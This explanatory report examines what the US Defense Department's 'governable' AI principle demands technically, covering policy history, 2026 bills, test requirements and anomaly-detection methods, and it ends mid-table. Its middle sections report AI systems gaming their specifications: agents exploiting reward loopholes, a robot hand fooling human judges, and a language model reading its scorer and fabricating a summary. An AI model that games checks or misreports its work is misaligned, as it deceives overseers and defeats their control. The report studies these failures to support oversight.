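# What the requirement that defense AI be governable demands technically

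## What the governable principle says and where it applies

"Governable" is one of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) that the US Department of Defense adopted on 24 February 2020. The others are "responsible", "equitable", "traceable" and "reliable". The Department considers a system governable if it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and if a person or an automatic mechanism can disengage or deactivate it when it behaves in unintended ways. The principles cover combat and non-combat functions, so the requirement applies both to target-recognition software on a drone and to a program that schedules aircraft repairs. A NATO principle and a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 use nearly the same wording.

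Recent documents use two names for the Department of Defense. A September 2025 executive order gave it the secondary designation "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

### Four demands in one sentence

The governable principle is set out in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. It commits the Department to building AI that does its intended job and can "detect and avoid unintended consequences". It also requires a way to "disengage or deactivate" any system in use that shows unintended behavior. Detecting, avoiding, disengaging and deactivating each require different engineering.

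Suppose a drone searches a valley for military trucks and reports what it finds. To detect an unintended consequence, the drone, or a person or system monitoring it, must detect that something is going wrong, for example that the software has begun to label farm sheds as trucks after a snowfall. Avoiding the consequence requires a warning early enough for the drone to switch to a better action before the false report reaches a gun crew. Disengaging the drone means making it stop its search or hand control to a pilot while it keeps running. Deactivating it means shutting off the aircraft or one of its functions, such as the recognition software alone.

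Shutting off the whole aircraft in flight would make it crash onto whatever is below. Engineers therefore pair a stop with a safe state, a condition such as loitering, landing or holding fire in which a stopped system does acceptably little harm. The 2020 text does not include this idea, so under a literal reading, a drone that crashes when shut off meets its last requirement.

The principle applies "detect" and "avoid" to unintended consequences, but "disengage" and "deactivate" to systems that show unintended behavior. A drone can work exactly as designed and still contribute to an unintended strike if a commander misreads its correct report. It can also misbehave harmlessly, for example by circling a field twice. The requirement to detect and avoid consequences covers future effects in the world, whereas the requirement to be able to stop a system applies only once the system has shown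 unintended behavior. The sentence contains no numbers, so the Department promised these abilities without specifying how often they must work or how fast.

### What the Department cut from the 2019 draft

The sentence began as a recommendation from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outsiders that could only advise, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The Board spent 15 months on the work, heard from more than 100 experts and tested its ideas in a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses. The October 2019 draft in the Board's *AI Principles* called for systems that could detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption". It also wanted a "human or automated" means of disengaging or deactivating any system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

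The most important cut from the draft is "human or automated", which made clear that either a person's command or an onboard monitor could stop the system. The final wording doesn't specify who or what must be able to stop it. A contractor could deliver one drone that only its own software can stop and another that only an operator can stop, and claim compliance for both. The final wording also leaves open whether governing a machine requires that people be able to stop it. The draft would have settled that question, since "or" permits a stop that no human controls.

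Cutting "escalatory" did not change the principle's scope, because "or other" already covered every kind of behavior, but it did remove the only example. Escalatory behavior is action likely to widen or intensify a conflict, as when an unmanned patrol boat answers a warning shot with aimed fire. A tester working from the 2019 draft would have known to stage such a scenario. Escalation also depends on how an opponent interprets an act, so a boat can escalate a standoff while working to specification. Under the 2020 text, each program office decides whether that counts as unintended.

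The Department widened the draft by replacing "harm or disruption" with "consequences". Under the draft, a detector could ignore unintended effects that caused no harm or disruption, but the final text, read literally, requires it to catch every unintended effect, which no detector does. The Department also used firmer language, writing that it "will" design its AI this way, whereas the Board had proposed the principles as a goal and conceded that no organization had solved the problems they involve. The Department did not explain these changes in its announcement.

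Under the neighboring principle, "reliable", the Board wanted each system to have an explicit "domain of use" and wanted testing to stay within it. The Department replaced this useful term with "uses". The Board's phrase is close to what engineers call an operating domain, the stated range of tasks, places, conditions and opponents for which a system was designed and tested. For the truck-finding drone, the domain might be daylight, altitudes below 3,000 meters, bare ground, and undisguised vehicles of listed types. A monitor can only flag a departure from limits that somebody wrote down, and a use such as "finding trucks" doesn't specify whether the drone was designed to work in snow.

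### The allied versions

NATO adopted its AI principles in October 2021 and revised its text in July 2024, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site. Its principle of governability repeats the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences almost word for word, but differs in two ways. It puts appropriate human-machine interaction first among the things a system must allow for, and so mentions people explicitly, though vaguely. It also lists disengagement and deactivation as examples of steps that someone might take when a system shows unintended behavior, so an ally could comply with some other remedy, such as restricting a drone to a smaller area.

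The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is looser still. The US State Department launched it in February 2023, and other governments have since endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. Under the November 2023 version, states should put in place appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and the ability to respond by disengaging or deactivating systems. All these texts share a vocabulary, but only the American principle makes the ability to disengage or deactivate a flat requirement.

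### Where the principle has force: weapons

For most military software, the 2020 principle stands alone, as a policy that the Secretary of Defense adopted and a later secretary can change. Weapons are also subject to DoD Directive 3000.09 (DoDD 3000.09), which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued in November 2012. The current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and binds every part of the Department. It requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A reviewer who finds that nobody can stop a weapon therefore has grounds to refuse it, but the repair scheduler faces no comparable review.

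The rules that apply to a weapon depend on its category, which depends partly on how the weapon is operated. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. An operator-supervised one does the same while a person watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. If its owner changed that procedure, the same drone would fall into a different category.

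The directive and the principle also overlap only partly. The Defense Innovation Board pointed out in 2019 that some autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that the directive at the time did not address AI as such. A homing weapon with hand-written rules falls only under the directive, while a language model that summarizes intelligence reports falls only under the principle, even if a targeting decision relies heavily on the summary.

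### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, does not refer to the 2020 principles. Under the heading of assurance, it requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and that no vendor can disable a system troops depend on.

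The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's "operation and outcomes" and to "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring corresponds to detecting. Corrective action is broader than disengaging or deactivating, since retraining the truck-finder over the following month would qualify. The definition does not include the requirement that the machine itself avoid bad consequences. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, and a highly steerable system might still have no off switch.

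The 2026 definition of robustness is harder to reconcile with the 2020 language. The White House defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, expressly including those outside its intended operating conditions. A drone flying over snow that it never trained on should notice and perhaps break off under the 2020 approach, but should keep performing under the 2026 definition. A good design can do some of both, continuing where its margin is adequate and stopping where it is not, but somebody has to set that margin, and the memorandum has no rule for doing so. It does direct agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability, which suggests that suppliers cannot yet deliver these properties.

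The memorandum also gave the Secretary 90 days to update DoDD 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes this annual cycle. Arizona Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to question whether the deadline left enough time to analyze the risk that hastily fielded weapons pose to American troops.

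The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. On 24 July, Just Security described the update as pending, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also gave early September as the due date. No announcement of a new directive had been found by 2 December. The Department may have missed its deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. The contents of any revision are unknown, and the January 2023 directive is the latest version that contractors and testers can read.

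### Whether the 2020 principles still hold

The public record does not show that the Department has withdrawn or reaffirmed the principles, but there is strong evidence that they have lost favor. According to Defense One (2026), the Department's January 2026 AI strategy included "responsible AI" among the obstacles to remove. The relevant section is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth also ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, interpreted that order as implying that earlier restraints were open to reassessment.

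The campaign group Human Rights Watch goes further in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), saying that the January memo "apparently" removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. That is probably too strong. The requirement is in DoDD 3000.09, and Liang still described it as established there in the summer. The president's June order to update the directive also makes most sense if the directive was still in force.

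The 2020 announcement now appears in a "historical collection" on the Department's website, under a banner warning that some of the information may be outdated. The banner shows only that the page is old, because it also heads the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the press release for the latest public version of that directive.

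It seems that the principles remain formally in force and that the 2023 directive still ties weapons to them, though the Department's present leadership shows little interest in either. The principles are also fragile because, as an expert told Small Wars Journal, the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. Congress has so far legislated only on peripheral matters. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records an enacted provision on notification of waivers of the directive.

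The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff of California, would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025". That date fixes the text as it stood before the present administration took office. The bill would also require the Secretary to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect.

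### The attempt to put the wording into law

A more consequential bill appeared the same day, 8 June 2026. Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the defense appropriations subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee respectively, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. Its governable clause keeps the 2020 vocabulary but assigns the abilities to human operators. The Secretary would have to deploy AI so that operators "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences or behaviors" and keep "a means for human intervention" to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior".

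That answers the question the Department left open when it cut "human or automated". An automatic cut-out would still be lawful, but it could no longer be the only one. The bill changes detection just as much. The 2020 wording allowed a drone to detect the snow and correct itself without alerting anyone, but under the bill the operator must be able to notice the problem, so the drone needs a display, a data link and some signal that a person can interpret. The added word "illegal" covers a case that "unintended" misses, in which a system does exactly what its commander intended but the intended act is unlawful.

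The exceptions narrow the clause considerably. It would not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools that the Department reasonably judges non-lethal, or operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, to intercept time-critical or massed attacks. The Secretary could also exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, if no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days. The 2020 principle has no exceptions. Enacting the Coons-Reed bill as introduced would therefore give the requirement legal force for many weapons, but an unarmed system such as a robotic supply truck would still be covered only by the principle.

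The bill's best route to enactment is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for fiscal year 2027 that, according to Liang, largely tracks the Coons-Reed text. The draft's requirements include supervision by human operators, ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. The committee also wants an incident repository to record unintended behavior and near misses. It is unclear whether the draft keeps the governable clause word for word, since "largely tracks" leaves room for edits.

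By contrast, the House Armed Services Committee would tell the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would let it decide the details. The full House passed its defense bill 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version was still the committee draft on 15 October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers had not yet agreed on one text, which they would have to do before the clause could become law.

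### Models, agents and tests

The 2020 principle covers both older software and the newest AI, but most of the difficulty in meeting it comes from systems that learn. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program feeds it examples, such as photographs labeled "truck" or "not truck", measures its errors, and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce them. After enough repetitions, the model labels new photographs well. Because no engineer wrote the rule it uses, engineers cannot check that rule against the specification by reading it. The designers' intentions shaped the model only through the examples they chose and the way they measured error.

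In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the system's own actions. At each step the system observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the total reward it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A drone might earn reward for each truck it finds and lose some for the fuel it uses. An operator who interrupts the search changes the total, and so can change what the drone learns.

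A language-model agent is built on a trained model that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers give the model a goal and connect it to software that carries out the steps it writes, such as searching a database or sending a message, and returns the results so the model can write the next step. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare," in which such agents plan and execute actions in many steps, and Just Security found it unclear where these agents would fall under the directive's definitions. Deactivating an agent is less simple than deactivating a drone, because shutting off the model does not recall the orders it has already sent.

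Three kinds of testing bear on whether any of these systems is governable. In developmental testing, engineers try the system under controlled conditions while they are still building it, compare the results with the specification and fix what fails. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a finished or nearly finished system in realistic conditions, preferably with somebody playing a determined enemy. The Coons-Reed bill would require both. In acceptance testing, a system must pass the government's tests before the government takes delivery or puts it into service. Acceptance testing may reuse results from the other two, but it ends in a pass or a fail, so it needs a written criterion, such as that the drone breaks off its search within two seconds of the command in at least 99 trials out of 100. The governable principle specifies the action but not the time limit or the success rate,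 which the people who write the contract have to set.

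## What makes behavior unintended

The governable principle uses the word "unintended" twice without defining it, and the word has three plausible readings. Behavior can be unintended because it departs from the specification, as when the truck-finding drone is told to report trucks but reports sheds after a snowfall. Behavior can also satisfy the specification but differ from what the commander meant. For example, the drone might correctly report every truck in the valley, including forty burned-out wrecks, when the commander meant trucks that could still carry troops. Finally, the drone can do what everyone wanted but with a consequence nobody foresaw, as when it finds exactly the trucks the commander had in mind, and the enemy notices which valley it keeps visiting and mines the road.

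Departures and mismatches are unintended behavior, but the mined road is only an unintended consequence, which the principle's stopping clauses do not literally cover. The same stop control would work in all three situations if someone or something recognized the need to use it.

### What a machine can check by itself

A machine can check its own behavior only against a standard it can compute with, which a specification can supply. If the specification sets a minimum height of 30 meters, the drone can check its compliance by comparing its altimeter reading with that number. It cannot check its reports against the commander's unwritten preference for working trucks, because that preference is not stored in its system. A specification also cannot include consequences that nobody foresaw.

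Even a written standard is not always enough for a machine to detect its own errors. "Label trucks correctly" is a clear instruction, but the drone has no list of the real trucks in the valley to check its labels against. The Defense Innovation Board raised this problem for predictive software in its 2019 supporting document, noting that there may be no "ground truth", or known right answer, to compare an output with. A machine can therefore check its own height, speed, position and battery fairly well, but its own recognition much less well. For recognition, engineers instead use statistical detection, which flags unusual inputs rather than wrong answers.

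Developers also train models on human judgments and use them to score behavior, since people often find it easier to judge a result than to specify it. A model trained this way is still only an approximate standard for what people mean. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, describe an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robotic hand and chose the ones that looked closest to grasping an object. The hand learned to move in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it seemed to have taken hold. The judges knew what they meant by grasping, but the hand still got their approval. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues to depth.

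Treating every surprise as a fault can also rule out useful behavior. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move so unorthodox that experts suspected an operator's error, but it helped win the game. A monitor that blocked whatever its designers had not expected would have blocked that move. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place such moves on a spectrum with harmful shortcuts and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

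### Four hard cases

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an early example from naval aviation. In 1997, the researcher Robert Feldt set out to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that the aircraft hooks. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores many candidate programs, keeps the best, varies them and scores them again. Programs scored well if they put little stress on the aircraft and pilot.

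Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so violently that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero and gave a perfect score to a landing that would probably have torn the aircraft apart. A monitor that used the same calculation would have approved the landing too. Feldt caught the error only because the results looked too good for such a hard problem.

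With an independent force gauge and a written limit, the same braking would have been an ordinary departure that a machine could flag. Each time engineers find a loophole and write a rule against it, one more kind of misbehavior changes from a mismatch to a departure that a machine can check for.

A related fault, goal misgeneralization, needs a different remedy. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as meeting the intended objective in training but pursuing another in deployment. If every truck in the training photographs was on a road, the truck-finder might learn to look for dark shapes on roads and then miss trucks in fields. The drone would need more varied training, and rewriting the specification would not help because it was already correct.

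Outdated orders are harder to classify. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If a drone finds and correctly identifies one of them, the commander might still want it destroyed, or might have wanted only to stop the formation's advance. Just Security considers it uncertain whether the swarm should have authority to hunt for individual tanks. A commander can give the order an expiry time and a boundary, which the drone can check, but the drone can't detect that events have overtaken the order after ten minutes if it expires after thirty.

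Enemy deception can make a system depart from its specification in a way the system cannot detect. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, a drone may drift two kilometers off its route while its instruments show it on course and its own check finds full compliance. In DoDD 3000.09, the Department of Defense uses "failure" to cover loss of intended function from any cause, and the listed causes include jamming, spoofing and decoys. This is more sensible than arguing that the drone behaved as designed, given the data it received. The governable principle has no such list, but it would be odd to excuse a system from it whenever an enemy caused the error.

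Two systems can also cause harm together even when each works as designed. For example, two rival unmanned patrol boats might each be programmed to respond to the other's approach by moving toward it at 1.2 times its last speed. If the first approaches at 2 meters per second, the speed after ten responses is 2 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 12.4 meters per second, and the boats are racing toward each other. Both boats have followed their specifications, though neither navy meant to start a chase. The Defense Innovation Board compared such clashes between AI systems to a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse in which automated traders react to one another. It suggested borrowing the stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading at preset thresholds. A speed cap of 5 meters per second would stop the boats' escalation, but the designers would have to anticipate the chase to include it.

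### Ways around the rules

Writing more rules makes more misbehavior checkable, but it may not be enough to govern AI systems. When the Defense Innovation Board presented its principles at Georgetown University in October 2019, Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the Board, described trying to govern such systems and "them discovering very tricky ways around the rules", according to CSET, a Georgetown research center. He thought this unpredictability might be among the most dangerous things about them.

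Dharna and colleagues report that researchers trained software agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II and rewarded them for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had regenerating shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, because this earned more reward than destroying the enemy. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

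Language models also do this after their training has ended. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested leading 2025 models in eight settings. In most settings, every model gamed its specification at least some of the time. In one, the model had to summarize articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later versions gamed their specifications 32% to 170% more often. Forbidding particular exploits, or letting a model give up on an impossible task, cut the rate substantially but not to zero.

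These were games and office tasks, and the rules did help. What the results imply also depends on the system. A flight controller that has stopped learning cannot search for new loopholes on patrol, so inspectors have a fair chance of finding its unintended behavior before delivery, but a language-model agent can work out a new loophole in the middle of a mission.

### "Unintended engagement", a narrower term

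DoDD 3000.09 mostly avoids these difficulties by focusing on a narrower problem, the "unintended engagement". The term was already in the 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. The Department of Defense defines it as the use of force against people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

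Under the directive, the intentions that count are those of the people who command or operate the weapon, even if a designer meant something else when writing the software years earlier. The definition also ties the term to an event that investigators can often establish afterward, namely that force struck something nobody had chosen to strike. An attack on a school bus that the software misclassified as a truck is an unintended engagement. The boats' chase is not one until somebody fires. A surveillance drone's false report that a road is empty is not one either, even if a convoy then drives into an ambush.

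The directive also allows some risk. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, and expressly does not require the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The governable principle does not include this allowance. The directive does address unintended behavior more broadly in its review before fielding. Officials must verify that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors", a phrase the directive does not define.

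### Requirements for a patrol drone

A hypothetical machine shows how much of the governable principle a contract can express. Suppose the Army contracts for an unarmed quadcopter to patrol the 6-kilometer fence around a supply depot. It carries a camera and recognition software that alerts a guard to people and vehicles. A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator determines where the quadcopter flies and where the camera points. The quadcopter's operating domain is daylight, clear air, wind below 10 meters per second, and the area within 100 meters of the fence. Because DoDD 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms, only the 2020 principle applies.

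The designers first have to turn the patrol into numbers. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) shows how engineers do this for a real controller, rewarding it for staying in flight and counting a training run as a failure if the aircraft sinks to within 10 centimeters of the floor or accelerates too hard. For the depot, the designers might divide the fence into 60 segments of 100 meters and award one point whenever a segment comes into view. At 10 meters per second, the drone completes a lap in ten minutes and earns 60 points. If it instead hovers between two segments and swings its camera from one to the other every two seconds, it earns 300 points in the same time but watches only 200 meters of fence.

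*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone collects its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. It also cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimizing it can lower the true reward. If J(π) is the total that a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) earns on the written reward, and J*(π) is its total on the true one, then the written reward is hackable if some pair of policies has J(π₂) > J(π₁) but J*(π₂) < J*(π₁). If the true reward is the number of different segments seen, the camera-swinging policy earns 300 on the written reward but only 2 on the true one, while the full lap earns 60 on both. The designers could reward only views of segments that have gone unseen for eight minutes, and add a written limit of twelve minutes between views of any segment.

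DoDD 3000.09 instructs two senior technology officials to draw up "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. It also provides a useful model by requiring a weapon to break off or ask the operator for more input if it cannot complete its engagement within the time and area its commander intends. The table applies the same approach to the patrol drone, using illustrative thresholds.

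| No. | Demand | Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect | Warn the operator when the drone breaks a written limit on height, speed, position or time between views of a segment | Within 1 second in at least 99 of 100 trials |
| 2 | Detect | Warn the operator of fog, snow, darkness or wind outside the operating domain | Within 10 seconds in at least 95 of 100 trials, with at most one false alarm per 20 flight hours |
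| 3 | Detect | Recognize when the patrol meets its specification but defeats its purpose | **No threshold can be written** |
| 4 | Avoid | Turn back before leaving the corridor or using the last 20% of the battery | At most one breach per 1,000 flight hours |
| 5 | Avoid | Prevent harmful consequences that nobody foresaw | **No threshold can be written** |
| 6 | Disengage | Break off the patrol and loiter on the operator's command | Within 2 seconds in at least 99 of 100 trials |
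| 7 | Disengage | Break off and start back to the landing pad when the command link fails | Within 5 seconds of the last valid signal in at least 99 of 100 trials |
| 8 | Deactivate | On command, shut off the recognition software alone, or land and stop the motors | Software off within 1 second, or motors stopped on the ground within 90 seconds, each in at least 99 of 100 trials |

A real program office would base the numbers on the site. For example, a drone flying at 10 meters per second travels 20 meters during the two seconds that requirement 6 allows, which is acceptable beside an empty field but not beside a runway. The office would also need a test plan to show that the drone meets each threshold.

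A threshold is a count of successes over trials, and a trial needs a right answer that the tester knows in advance. For requirement 3, testers could stage the camera-swinging trick and count how often the drone reports it. But once they know the trick, they can write a limit against it, as the twelve-minute rule does, and it then falls under requirement 1. That leaves requirement 3 with only the tricks that nobody has thought of, which testers cannot stage. They also cannot stage the unforeseen consequences that requirement 5 covers.

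The program office can still shrink both categories. The Defense Innovation Board recommended that designers and users build a catalog of possible failures, including enemy manipulation, influences missing from the designers' models, and errors that arise between people and machines. The Army could also have the guard commander review recorded patrols every week and ask whether they served the depot's security. A contract can schedule both tasks, but the people doing them, not the drone, would have to notice what the specification missed.

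## Detecting unintended behavior with anomaly detectors

A drone cannot check whether its own labels are correct, so engineers rely partly on anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike a system's training data or behavior unlike what they expect from it. When the inputs are images or text for a trained model, researchers usually call this out-of-distribution detection. The "distribution" is the mix of inputs that the training examples came from. If every training photograph showed bare ground, a photograph of a snow-covered valley would fall outside it.

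### Scores and thresholds

A detector computes a number S(x) for each input x, with higher numbers for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm when S(x) reaches a threshold λ. It can also score actions, such as a motor command or the last ten seconds of a flight path. In nearly all cases, some normal inputs score higher than some anomalous ones, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering λ catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms.

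AUROC, one of the two main measures researchers use to compare detectors, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%. The measure is convenient because it doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging an input, but a detector needs a threshold when it is used in the field.

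The second measure, FPR@95, fixes the threshold, but researchers define the measure in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, sets the threshold to catch 95% of novel images and counts the normal images that raise false alarms. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) sets it to accept 95% of normal images and counts the novel images that are wrongly accepted. A contract that demanded "FPR@95 below 10%" without specifying a definition would let the supplier choose which one to use.

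### Two ways to score an image

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a score based on the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The detector treats a low maximum probability as a sign of novelty, using the score S(x) = 1 − max_k p_k. If a frame has raw scores of 4 for truck, 1 for car and 0 for tank, the largest probability is 0.94 and S is 0.06. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.67 and S rises to 0.33. A threshold of 0.2 would flag only the second frame.

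This score has a weakness, because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, with nothing set aside for "none of these". If a cow produces raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the classifier labels it a truck with 94% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so the score still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

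The other common approach measures distance. Before a classifier assigns raw scores, it turns each image into a list of numbers called features, φ(x). *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a detector that measures how far these features lie from the average features μ_c of each known class c:

S(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

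This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The matrix Σ records how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together, so the formula gives less weight to differences in directions where normal images vary a lot. Suppose trucks have two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 5. A frame that is 3 units from the average on the first feature alone scores 3²/1² = 9. A frame that is 5 units away on the second alone scores only 5²/5² = 1, although its Euclidean distance from the average is greater.

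### Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance

Neither formula includes a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets one with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. An engineer first collects n normal frames that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and scores them. For each new frame x, the detector computes

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration frames that score at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

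and raises an alarm if p(x) is no greater than a chosen rate α. With 999 calibration frames and α = 0.01, an alarm goes off when at most nine calibration frames score as high as the new one.

The guarantee holds because a normal new frame is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 frames, so it lands in the top ten at most 1% of the time. This is true for any model and any score. However, the 1% limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration frames, the true rate for one particular set would typically fall between about 0.7% and 1.3%.

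The method assumes that the calibration frames and new normal frames are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Frames from June and October are not exchangeable, because the shadows are longer in October and the leaves have turned. Consecutive video frames aren't exchangeable either, and a thousand frames from half a minute of film provide little more than one sample of the weather.

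The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that ignored the camera and flagged 1% of frames at random would satisfy it while catching only 1% of anomalies.

### Adding up weak evidence

Some faults are too small to show up in a single reading. A slightly bent propeller might push a drone off course by less than an ordinary gust does, but always in the same direction. Sequential detectors add up such evidence over time. The best known, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), dates from the 1950s, when the British statistician E. S. Page developed it for industrial inspection. It keeps a running total:

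C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest reading, in standard deviations from normal, and k is an allowance subtracted at each step so that the running total, C_t, falls while readings are normal. The alarm goes off when C_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and a starting total of zero, readings of 1.0, 1.6 and 0.4 bring the total to 0.5, then 1.6, then 1.5.

Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The table gives approximate averages for a sensor that takes ten readings a second, with k = 0.5 and a fault that shifts every reading by one standard deviation. The averages assume independent readings that follow a bell curve.

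| Threshold h | Delay before detecting the fault | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
| 8 | 1.6 seconds | 32 minutes |
| 11.7 | 2.4 seconds | 21 hours |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially, so a slightly longer delay makes false alarms much rarer. A detector that tested each reading separately, tuned to the same rate of one false alarm in 21 hours, would take about 15 minutes on average to detect the fault. Detection is harder with real readings, because a gust lasts for many of them and raises the total even when there is no fault.

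Researchers have begun to test detectors on the behavior of learned controllers as well as on images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) ran eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simple simulation in which a trained policy lands a spacecraft. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. The strongest detector for changes in how the craft responded to its controls involved a trade-off with delay. Late observations were hard to assess without separate checks on false alarms. A real aircraft would also face wind, vibration and worn parts.

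### How well current detectors work

On standard image benchmarks, current detectors catch obvious novelties fairly well and subtle ones poorly. Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods, many of them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They split the novel images into "near" sets, which are hard for detectors to tell from ImageNet, and easier "far" sets. A method called ASH reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the far sets but 78.2% on the near ones. No method was best on every benchmark, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, ASH scored 78.5% on the far sets and 75.3% on the near ones, well below the old confidence baseline.

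The newest results on the same data come from Lee and Kang (October 2026), who averaged each detector's results over 11 ImageNet classifiers. Mahalanobis++ is an updated distance score that first scales the features to a common length. Lee and Kang's own score, VarRatio, divides the distance to the nearest class by the variance of the distances to all classes, so an image scores as strange if it is far from every class by about the same amount. The table shows the share of novel images that each detector missed when it raised false alarms on 5% of normal ones.

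| Detector | AUROC, near | Missed, near | AUROC, far | Missed, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence baseline | 77.2% | 73.2% | 85.2% | 53.6% |
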